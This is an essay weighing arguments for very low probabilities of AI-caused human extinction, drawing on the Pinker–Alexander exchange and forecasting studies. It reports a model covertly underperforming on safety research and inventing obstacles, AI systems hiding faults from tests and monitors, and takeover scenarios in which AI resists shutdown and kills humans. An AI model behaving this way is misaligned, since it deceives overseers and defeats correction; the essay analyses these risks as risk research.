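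These experiments help estimate how likely a confident person's argument is to be flawed, but not how likely extinction is if the argument is flawed. A participant judging which of two causes of death is more common has a 50 percent chance of being right by guessing, so she is often wrong when her reasoning fails, but someone who dismisses a remote danger for a bad reason will usually still be right. The trivia results therefore don't show that a person who puts extinction at 0.1 percent should say 15 percent instead.

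Slate Star Codex compares a credence of one in a million to making a million predictions about technology, all as hard as the one about AI, with only one error. At 25 to a page, the predictions would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and nobody could write that many with only one error. A credence of 0.1 percent allows one error in a thousand predictions, which would fill only 40 pages. That is still hard, but a careful person might manage it if she could choose predictions that were unlikely to fail for the same reason.

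### When a very low credence is safe

Sometimes, however, we can be far more certain than this without any special skill. If you hold one ticket in a lottery with a hundred million tickets, you should put your chance of winning at one in a hundred million. You might be wrong about how the lottery works, and somebody may even have rigged it, but you have no reason to think they rigged it in your favour. Your fallback credence if your reasoning is wrong is therefore also one in a hundred million, and the formula leaves your credence unchanged. The same goes for Thorstad's tiny credence in compulsory Christmas carols, an example from his blog Reflective Altruism, because it doesn't rest on any particular argument that might fail.

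From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* uses coins to attack the idea that an unprecedented disaster automatically deserves a probability of 1 percent or more. The chance that 40 coins all land heads is below one in a trillion, and the blog post argues that many large, complicated systems also push probabilities close to 0 or 1. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 1 percent as a minimum. But the one-in-a-trillion figure assumes that the coins are fair. If there is one chance in a million that a prankster has supplied only double-headed coins, the chance of 40 heads is about one in a million. The post answers that well-supported patterns should stand until someone produces evidence against them. They should count for a lot, but how much they can lower our estimate of the risk depends on how sure we are that they apply to superintelligence.

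The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone's argument puts extinction at 99.99 percent, with the same 5 percent chance of a flaw and the same fallback of 10 percent. The overall estimate falls to about 95.5 percent, so humanity's chance of survival rises from 0.01 to 4.5 percent, a 450-fold increase. If the argument gives 99 percent, the overall estimate is about 94.6 percent. Moderate estimates hardly change, with 12 percent falling only to 11.9.

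Correcting an estimate for possible error can also count the same doubt twice. A forecaster who says 0.1 percent may be reporting what her argument yields, in which case she still has to allow for error, or she may have already allowed for it. If a critic corrects her final figure regardless, the same reasoning would justify correcting the result again. Suppose the argument has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10 percent if it is. An estimate of 0.01 percent then becomes 0.51 percent after one correction, 0.98 after two and 4 after ten. Repeated corrections move every estimate toward 10 percent, even one that started at 99.99. Whoever applies the formula should apply it once, to the output of a particular argument.

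Most of the disagreement is then about which estimate to fall back on if the argument is flawed. The forecaster whose argument gives 0.01 percent and has a 5 percent chance of being flawed could fall back on one of the averages that Freitas-Groff calculated from past events. His figure for alleged extinction threats, 0.0054 percent, would leave her total at about 0.01 percent. His figure for threatening inventions, 3.9 percent, would raise it to 0.2 percent, and his figure for displaced species, 6.7 percent, would raise it to 0.34 percent. The formula doesn't determine which of these she should use, so it can't show that 0.1 percent is unsound.

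She shouldn't simply choose the lowest figure, though. The fallback is her credence given that her argument has failed, so it may depend on how the argument failed. If she relied on the claim that ordinary training makes AI safe, learning that it doesn't should alarm her and raise her fallback above her starting point. An arithmetic mistake in a calculation about mammals would give her much less reason for alarm.

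### A figure that model error does refute

The historian Richard Carrier once gave an estimate so low that no reasonable fallback could justify it. Answering questions about AI risk, he considered two kinds of badly made AI. The first has more power than its makers intended, but people can still overcome it. He expected this kind to cause deaths, but put its chance of causing extinction below 10^-20. The second is so powerful that people can't take its power away. He thought the chance of extinction would be between a third and two thirds if anyone built it, but put the chance that it would ever exist below 10^-20.

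The estimate for AI that people can overcome is nearly true by definition. The estimate that nobody will ever build AI they can't overcome is a prediction. Carrier argued for it on the grounds that AI depends on power grids and on servers that people can smash or bomb, and that any attempt to replace them would be too obvious to succeed. Even someone who finds this convincing should not put the odds that the prediction is wrong at one in 10^20. To justify those odds, Carrier would have to be able to make about 230 equally difficult predictions every second since the Big Bang and expect only one mistake.

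Suppose, generously, that his argument has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, there is a 1 percent chance that somebody builds an AI that people can't control. The overall chance of such an AI is then one in a hundred million, which is a trillion times his limit. To keep his figure, he would have to put the chance of such an AI below one in a hundred trillion even after learning that his argument was wrong.

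## Are the arguments for a very low risk strong enough?

Someone who allows for mistakes in her own reasoning can still put the risk at 0.1 percent, but only if she has good reasons to think the danger is small. Optimists tend to give the same five reasons: superintelligence is far off or the idea makes no sense, intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, engineers will correct faults step by step, killing every human is physically very hard, and institutions will react in time.

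All five arguments have well-known replies. Gowers pictures a dispute like this as a stack of layers, with the arguments people think of first at the bottom, then the usual replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. He began to think hard about extinction when he joined the advisory panel of a safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, and he admits that until recently his own arguments against the danger came from the bottom layer. He thinks this is probably why a three-hour conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025 was never released. Gowers takes no position on how large the risk is, and the usual replies can be wrong. But anyone who bases a very low estimate on one of these arguments needs an answer to the usual reply.

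She also needs to know how much the reason lowers the risk. If she starts at 20 percent, a reason that halves the risk takes her to 10 percent, one that cuts it tenfold takes her to 2 percent, and one that cuts it a hundredfold takes her to 0.2 percent. A good argument against extinction can easily seem to settle the question when it has only halved the risk.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander have recently argued the two sides in a lively exchange. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that such debates reward zingers and reveal little about the truth. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI that makes paperclips uses our bodies as raw material. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker replied at much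 greater length on 23 November.

Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, gives no estimate from Pinker, only his retort that such numbers are "moods with decimal points". We can still judge Pinker's arguments by how much they should change the estimate of someone who does use numbers.

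### Is superintelligence incoherent, or just far off?

Pinker thinks that people who fear superintelligence misunderstand what intelligence is. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to particular goals in particular domains, and thought it made no sense to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence. In his 2026 letter, he makes a similar point more carefully, arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He concludes that nobody should extrapolate from animals through clever humans to a machine that knows everything.

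Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the ordinary sense of the word "intelligent". He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He also argues that intelligence is, to a useful degree, one thing. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something like it in rats, and across species of primates and birds. It shows up in AI too, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

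Alexander is right about coherence. A system made entirely of gadgets could still be superintelligent if it had enough good ones. The evidence about *g* is less decisive than he suggests. Each generation of models has had more computing power and more data of every kind, so we would expect its abilities to rise together. That doesn't guarantee that skills that are hard to practise on a computer, such as running a secret laboratory, will keep rising with the rest.

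Pinker's point about experiments also holds despite the reply. A superintelligence designing a lethal virus might need to test it, and tests take time and leave traces. That makes extinction slower and harder to bring about, but it is no reason to think that nobody will build the system.

Pinker's record on AI progress is poor. In 2022 he guessed that larger models would keep failing simple puzzles, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could do this. In 2023 he pointed out that the chatbots of the day couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Since then, as Alexander notes, an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer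 for generations. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so just below human ability. Bensinger and colleagues point to Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best.

The remaining argument is that superintelligence is still far off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why the final stage of development might be short. AI systems can help improve algorithms, design better chips and produce more of them, and each improvement makes the systems better at finding the next. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of those who answered a further question thought there was at least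 an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point.

Some of this feedback has begun. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If that pace held, progress expected to take twenty years would take ten. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks where success is easy to check, and much of what a superintelligence would have to do is neither well specified nor easy to check. Outsiders also can't fully examine the case for the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that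 METR found most informative.

Sceptics have serious arguments. Rendall and colleagues name David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* as perhaps one of the two strongest pieces against runaway growth in intelligence. Thorstad argues, among other things, that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part. Other sceptics note that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes anything. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their outlook on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed the world as people slowly learned to use them, and they reject the idea that AI is a separate species.

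These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it will arrive by 2100. Someone who gives it an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 can lower her estimate of the extinction risk by a fifth, and someone who gives it 50 percent can halve hers. To lower her estimate tenfold, she would have to put the chance of arrival by 2100 at 10 percent, which was far below the researchers' view even in 2023. The claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea shouldn't lower anyone's estimate.

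### Intelligence without ambition

Even a very intelligent machine might not try to rule anybody. Pinker writes in Popular Science that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". Humans and chimpanzees compete for dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, whereas engineers build AI systems to be useful. A system that could prove theorems would not start trying to seize territory merely because it got better at proving them.

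Gowers used to hold a simpler version. He thought an AI would have to want to kill us, and that it was far from clear that an AI wants anything. The usual reply is that a chess program has no feelings about its king, but defends it because positions without a king score badly. Similarly, if a system reliably chooses actions that bring about a certain result, people who stand in the way are in the same danger whether or not the system wants anything in the human sense.

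Even if Pinker is right that AI will have no desire for conquest, it could still have a reason to take control. A system with almost any large, long-term goal would do better with more resources and worse if someone switched it off. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with several others in 2025, has an ending in which an AI acts for this kind of reason. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills the remaining humans because they have become "too much of an impediment", not because it longs to dominate them. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this passage as an example of a doom scenario.

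Pinker's premise also gives a reason to worry. If goals are independent of intelligence, then intelligence doesn't bring kindness or respect for property or life either, and somebody has to build those in. Bensinger and colleagues argue that superintelligent systems are very likely to pursue goals, because systems that do are so useful, and that these are very likely to be the wrong goals, because developers can't yet specify goals reliably.

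In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when they described it as capabilities research. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

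The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work, so it shouldn't be read as the start of a coup. OpenAI says that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, an open refusal would arguably have been right. It is good for a model to have scruples, but nobody at OpenAI had set out to build one that would quietly do a bad job. The case therefore counts against the assumption that AI systems will have only the dispositions that engineers intend. Pinker's argument depends on that assumption or one close to it.

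The argument still removes one reason for expecting hostility, and it gives us reason to doubt anyone who assumes that intelligence naturally leads to a struggle for power. Many AI systems may also pursue limited goals that give them no reason to seize anything. I think this could justify halving an estimate of the risk. To cut it tenfold, one would have to believe either that developers will seldom build systems with long-term goals or that such systems will nearly always end up with the right goals. But companies are promising systems with long-term goals when they promise agents that can run a project for months.

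### Correcting faults as they appear

People who trust engineering expect superintelligent AI systems to turn out safe. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker described AI as a technology like any other, which people develop gradually, test before they use, and keep adjusting for safety. Aeroplanes, for example, used to crash often. Investigators studied each crash, manufacturers changed their designs, and flying became one of the safest ways to travel, even though nobody had a theory of perfect safety before the first flight.

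This is the most promising of the five reasons, because it could hold even if all the worries about goals are justified. Training doesn't have to produce good goals on the first attempt if developers notice bad ones and try again. They can also practise on weak systems, whose faults do little harm, before they build strong ones.

But the method works only if people can notice the failures and survive them. An air crash is obvious and doesn't kill the investigators. AI failures can be harder to notice, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the covert underperformance. A capable system with something to hide would have more reason to behave well during tests than at any other time, so developers would learn little from its passing them. In *AI 2027*, the superintelligent system waits until the developers believe they have solved alignment. If a system strong enough to take control has a fault,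 developers may not get another chance to correct it.

An optimist can fairly answer that the company found the problem, measured it carefully and told the public, which is how step-by-step correction is supposed to work. It is still unclear whether this process will find nearly every dangerous fault in systems that are increasingly good at AI research, while the time between generations gets shorter.

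A small calculation shows how demanding "nearly every" is. Suppose developers build ten generations of AI that are strong enough to be lethal. Each has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that would lead to extinction, and testing catches a fixed share of such faults:

P(a fault gets through) = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × share missed)¹⁰

If testing catches 90 percent of the faults, each generation carries a 1 percent risk and the total risk across generations is about 9.6 percent. If it catches 99 percent, the total is about 1 percent. To keep the total at 0.1 percent, testing would have to catch 99.9 percent of the faults.

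The numbers are only an illustration, and they are calculated as if each generation's risk were independent, which ignores what engineers can learn from earlier generations. If engineers learn how to prevent a certain kind of fault, later generations should contain fewer faults of that kind. With enough learning, most of the danger would lie in the first one or two lethal generations, and catching 99 percent might be enough. But methods that work on one generation may fail on the next, which is better at finding ways round them.

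Confidence in engineers can reasonably lower the risk estimate tenfold. That requires a 90 percent chance that they will find and fix the dangerous faults in time, which is optimistic but not reckless, since thousands of capable people are working on the problem and have strong motives to solve it. Lowering the estimate a hundredfold requires a 99 percent chance. I don't see what could justify that much confidence at present, when the developers of a leading model can't explain why it underperforms and Anthropic, as Hubinger admits, has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

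### Killing everyone

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks that even if engineers fail and a hostile superintelligence gets loose, those who predict extinction still have to explain how it would kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) is willing to grant that the machines would be superintelligent, have a motive to kill us, and be impossible to unplug, but he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how this would lead to extinction. He calls the explanation in Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt he knows, but finds it weak and unconvincing. He also complains that they underestimate humanity and understand nothing about war.

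In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has studied nuclear war since the 1940s, considered three ways AI might cause extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not show that AI would definitely be able to kill everyone in any of these ways. Humans are numerous and adaptable, and live almost everywhere, so even an attack with every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. But the researchers could not rule out extinction. In their view, an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human help.

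The last of these requirements supports a point that Robbins attributes to Pinker. AI runs on chips that people make and electricity that people generate, so an AI that killed them would soon stop working. Pinker regards this dependence as insurance. It does seem to protect people for now, but it will end once robots can build and repair power stations and chip factories. Companies have obvious commercial reasons to develop such robots, and Alexander expects people to hand power over to AI themselves. An AI that could wait until it no longer depended on people would have no need to attack earlier.

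A disease that killed 99 percent of people would be far worse than anything in history, but it would still leave about 80 million alive. A second attack as deadly would leave 800,000, a third 8,000 and a fourth 80. One such attack would therefore fall far short of extinction, but four in a row would be enough. In practice, later attacks would kill a smaller share, because the survivors would be those who were hardest to reach or happened to be immune. But a superintelligence that had already defeated every army would have as many years as it needed to kill the rest. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the people in bunkers and submarines.

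The RAND researchers' first requirement, that the system aim to cause extinction, is too strict. Humans have driven many species extinct without aiming to, and an AI system could do the same to humans by taking over land and energy for other purposes until nobody could grow food. This would take longer than a plague, but hiding or immunity would offer little protection.

Pinker wrote in an earlier essay that disaster scenarios are easy to imagine. He is right, and the one in *AI 2027*, with its dozen biological weapons and a chemical spray that triggers them, is almost certainly wrong in its details. He also remarks that 2027, the year its authors thought most likely when they published, was only about six weeks away. But the killing in the scenario doesn't come until the middle of 2030, so an uneventful 2027 would show at most that the scenario was behind schedule.

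Refuting one scenario also doesn't refute the others. As Gowers describes it, a paper by Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, tries to classify the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios for each class. A classification can't establish how probable any class is, but a sceptic who reads it may see that explaining why a plague would leave survivors on remote islands doesn't rule out the other scenarios.

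Marcus can reasonably ask for more detail. The lack of it is a reason to doubt confident predictions of extinction, but a weaker reason to be confident of survival. A forecaster who assumes a takeover has happened still has to ask what would keep people alive for decades under a system that had no use for them. Rival systems might protect them, the AI might care about them slightly, or keeping a few thousand alive might take so few resources that the AI wouldn't bother to kill them.

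These arguments can lower an estimate more for the next ten years than for the whole century. Over ten years, the physical difficulty of killing everyone and the AI's dependence on human industry could cut the risk of extinction tenfold or more, since even a successful takeover might not kill everyone so soon. Over the century, I would say they cut it about threefold, or tenfold if someone has a positive reason to expect that the AI would leave people alone. Most of the probability removed from extinction moves to disempowerment or to a catastrophe with survivors, so a p(doom) that includes those outcomes barely falls.

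### Will institutions react in time?

Optimists about institutions say that people respond to serious harm with lawsuits, regulation and bans, as they have with drugs, aircraft and nuclear power. According to Robbins, Pinker's list of safeguards includes liability for harm, and both Pinker and Alexander want regulation. Events in the autumn of 2026 gave this hope some support. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recounts how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. A few years earlier, few people would have expected this from the heads of competing companies.

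But the White House pushed back, and Goertzel, who has worked on general AI for decades, thinks the call was never likely to succeed. Rendall and colleagues explain why even willing governments may find it hard to act. If a country believes that the first to build superintelligence could dominate the world, it will see each safety rule as helping its rival. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach general AI first, and the Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers it considers unnecessary. Arms control would also be harder for AI than it was for bombs, because inspectors can count missiles and aircraft but would have to rely on imprecise tests to measure AI capability.

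Rendall and colleagues don't regard the race as inevitable. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and the United States could avoid provoking it by putting safety and cooperation first. A forecaster might reasonably hope for this but shouldn't assume it will happen by default.

To prevent extinction, institutions need a clear warning, enough time to act on it, and the will to do so. If each has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 34 percent, and institutions cut the risk by about a third. For institutions to cut it tenfold, each condition would need a chance of nearly 97 percent. The warning may not come if dangerous systems hide their faults, which is also a problem for the optimists about engineering. The time to act is shrinking if METR is right about the pace of research. And every country that could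 build such a system needs the will to act, or at least those strong enough to stop the rest do.

A reduction of a third seems reasonable to me, and a half is defensible. I doubt we can say much more until governments have faced a warning that requires major sacrifices to heed.

### Which reasons can carry someone to 0.1 percent?

A forecaster could combine these reasons by first assuming that superintelligence will arrive by 2100 and that nothing will prevent extinction. That puts the risk at 100 percent, so she has to lower it a thousandfold to reach 0.1 percent. (She shouldn't start from Alexander's 20 or 33 percent, because he has presumably counted many of these reasons already.) The table shows how much each reason might lower the risk on two readings. The numbers are rough judgements, and each assumes that the safeguards above it have failed.

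| Reason | Cautious reading: divide the risk by | Hopeful reading: divide the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may not arrive by 2100 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| It may have no goals that conflict with ours | 2 | 2 |
| Engineers may correct the faults in time | 10 | 20 |
| Some people may survive a takeover | 3 | 10 |
| Institutions may step in | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Remaining risk of extinction** | **0.9%** | **0.1%** |

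The hopeful reading reaches 0.1 percent without any outlandish estimates. The boldest is a 95 percent chance that engineers succeed. The hopeful reading differs from the cautious one about as much as Garfinkel did from Carlsmith, and for the same reason. A person can therefore reach 0.1 percent for the whole century by combining strong confidence in engineering, a well-founded belief that a hostile superintelligence would leave some people alive, and modest support from the other arguments.

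The hopeful total is fragile, though. If engineers fail because progress is too fast, institutions will probably be too late as well, and losing their contribution doubles the total to 0.2 percent. If the faults slipped through because the system was far more capable than anyone realised, it would also be better at finding survivors. Replacing the 10 in the row for survivors with a 3 then raises the total to nearly 0.7 percent. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* mentions an idea that would help the forecaster, which is that intelligence brings diminishing returns. If extra intelligence soon stops adding to what a system can do in the physical world, then even an AI that outwitted its developers might be unable to hunt down everybody. But she would need evidence that the returns fall off before the system becomes able to do so.

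An estimate of 0.1 percent is much easier to justify for an early deadline. Someone forecasting for 2035 could put the chance of superintelligence by then at 40 percent, the chance that its goals conflict with ours at 50 percent, and the chance that people fail to correct it at 10 percent, which together give 2 percent. If she thinks a takeover would have only a 5 percent chance of killing everyone before the deadline, because the system would still need people to run its power stations, she reaches 0.1 percent without assuming that institutions would reduce the risk.

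Several popular reasons for a very low risk don't justify 0.1 percent, even together. The claim that superintelligence is a confused idea doesn't lower the risk, because the danger doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. The claim that AI wants nothing doesn't lower it either, because the danger doesn't depend on AI having desires. Dismissing the paperclip story as preposterous rules out only one scenario. Trust that governments will react in time might halve the risk, and so might the observation that intelligence brings no urge to conquer. Someone who starts at 20 percent and accepts both gets down to 5 percent, which is still fifty times 0.1 percent.

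## Do very low estimates come from ignorance or poor forecasting?

A careful person can reach 0.1 percent, but many people who give that figure may have reached it carelessly. Critics usually suspect either that these optimists have never properly considered the case for concern or that they are bad at predicting AI. Researchers have looked for evidence of both.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly come across the arguments about extinction from AI before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for even a smart person to absorb them. The institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 that bears directly on this.

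### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and later published a version in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The institute recruited 11 sceptics: nine superforecasters and two experts on particular risks. In the tournament, all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute found them through a wide search and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

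Participants debated on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

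By the end of the project, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had reacted to AI more seriously than they expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks before the project began. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

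Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the participants' estimates moved so little. At the end, they wrote down the best arguments for both sides, and the lists largely matched. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried position left out one of its arguments, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The omission is significant because that argument reverses the sceptics' favourite one, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

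So a person can study the case for concern for two working weeks, describe most of it accurately, and still put the risk at 0.12 percent, which refutes the claim that only ignorance could produce such a low estimate. We can't infer how many people would stay sceptical after the same education, because the institute chose people who had already stayed sceptical through months of the tournament.

Opponents in such projects also often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said about adversarial collaborations they had joined. About 34 percent reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and about 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Those scholars could often run an experiment together, but nobody can run one on superintelligence, so we should expect opponents in that debate to change their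 minds even less.

### What the sceptics doubted

The participants were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", which meant either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Disempowerment alone did not count. The sceptics' 0.12 percent is therefore very close to an estimate of extinction, and the worried group's 20 percent is much more alarming than a p(doom) of 20 percent that includes any loss of control.

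The institute also asked about less extreme outcomes, and the answers give some support to the idea that the sceptics doubted only that AI would kill literally everyone. The table shows the median answers. "Very bad outcome" means that AI causes extinction, halves the human population, or makes people so miserable that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

| Event | Sceptics | Worried participants |
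|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Very bad outcome from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Very bad outcome from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Very bad outcome from AI at any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than their total because medians need not add up.)

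The sceptics thought AI was about eight times as likely to kill most people as to cause an existential catastrophe. But the worried group's estimate of the chance that AI would kill most people was still 32 times the sceptics', so the groups disagree about much more than whether a few people would survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues stress how close the two groups came over a thousand years. Most of that agreement comes from widening the question from existential catastrophe to very bad outcomes, rather than from the longer period. The worried group's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For a very bad outcome by the same date, it was less than five times theirs. Extending the period to a thousand years brought the ratio down to 1.3. The groups' totals were then close, but the worried participants expected nearly all the danger before 2100, while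 the sceptics expected most of it afterwards.

Someone can therefore give a very low estimate of extinction by 2100 and still be seriously concerned about AI. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Several others said that even the risk they estimated, though far below the other side's figures, was too high given what was at stake.

These sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. They gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88 percent. The two groups differed over what would happen next. The median sceptic saw a 20 percent chance that people would develop such AI without widely deploying it, compared with 4 percent in the worried group. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant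 said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three sceptics said never.

The sceptics expected a long delay because some important tasks would keep needing people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and because robots would lag behind software. They thought cost or deliberate policy might also hold AI back. These are fair reasons to expect a delay of decades, but they hardly explain a delay of 350 years after AI has overtaken people at almost all mental work. If the sceptics' estimates depend on a date as late as 2450, that date is the weakest part of their case.

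### What would change their minds

Someone with a closed mind would struggle to name evidence that could change her estimate. The institute asked both sides to look for such evidence, in the form of questions that would be answered by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of a few others.

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median worried participant 25 percent. Such a conclusion would raise the median sceptic's estimate of an existential catastrophe tenfold, to 1 percent. Without it, the median worried participant's estimate would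 fall only from 25 percent to about 23.

Even answering this question would settle very little. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2 percent, and a worried participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake would hardly change and Yael would rise to 30.5 percent, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19. Both thought the second result more likely, so on average they could expect to end up about one point closer, which is roughly 5 percent of their disagreement.

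Some popular topics made no difference to the median person on either side. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. People who argue about these topics may therefore not be arguing about extinction.

Each side cared most about the opinions of people like themselves. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters' median estimate of extinction would rise by 2030 to at least 5 percent. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the worried group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates. If they did, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants would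 mostly treat such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared, which is reasonable. But someone who learns only from her own circle can miss evidence that people outside it have noticed.

The sceptics also considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI has killed large numbers of people on two occasions, and more on the second than on the first. After an hour's thought, the median sceptic would still put the risk of an existential catastrophe at only 1.3 percent. That is about ten times the starting figure, so the sceptics would be taking the deaths seriously, but it is still a calm response to such events and may seem stubborn.

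The answers to this question also depended on how long people thought about it. In an earlier ten-minute forecast for the institute, the sceptics' median was 0.32 percent, a quarter of their later figure. The worried group's median fell from 37 percent after ten minutes to 17 percent after an hour. Their answers after an hour ranged from 6 to 90 percent, because some of them thought that such disasters would make governments act in time. Neither side's figures are stable enough to treat as the output of a precise method.

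### Who foresaw the progress of AI?

Someone who understands every argument might still be a poor judge of where AI is going. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released a check on the short-run forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by then, on subjects that included AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

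Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI progress that occurred, while experts had assigned 24.6 percent. The superforecasters had predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts had predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

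A forecaster can be unlucky once or twice, and several of these misses may have had the same cause, since rapid progress in language models improved many kinds of results together. Even so, the misses and Todd's finding about more recent progress both count against anyone whose low estimate depends on AI advancing slowly.

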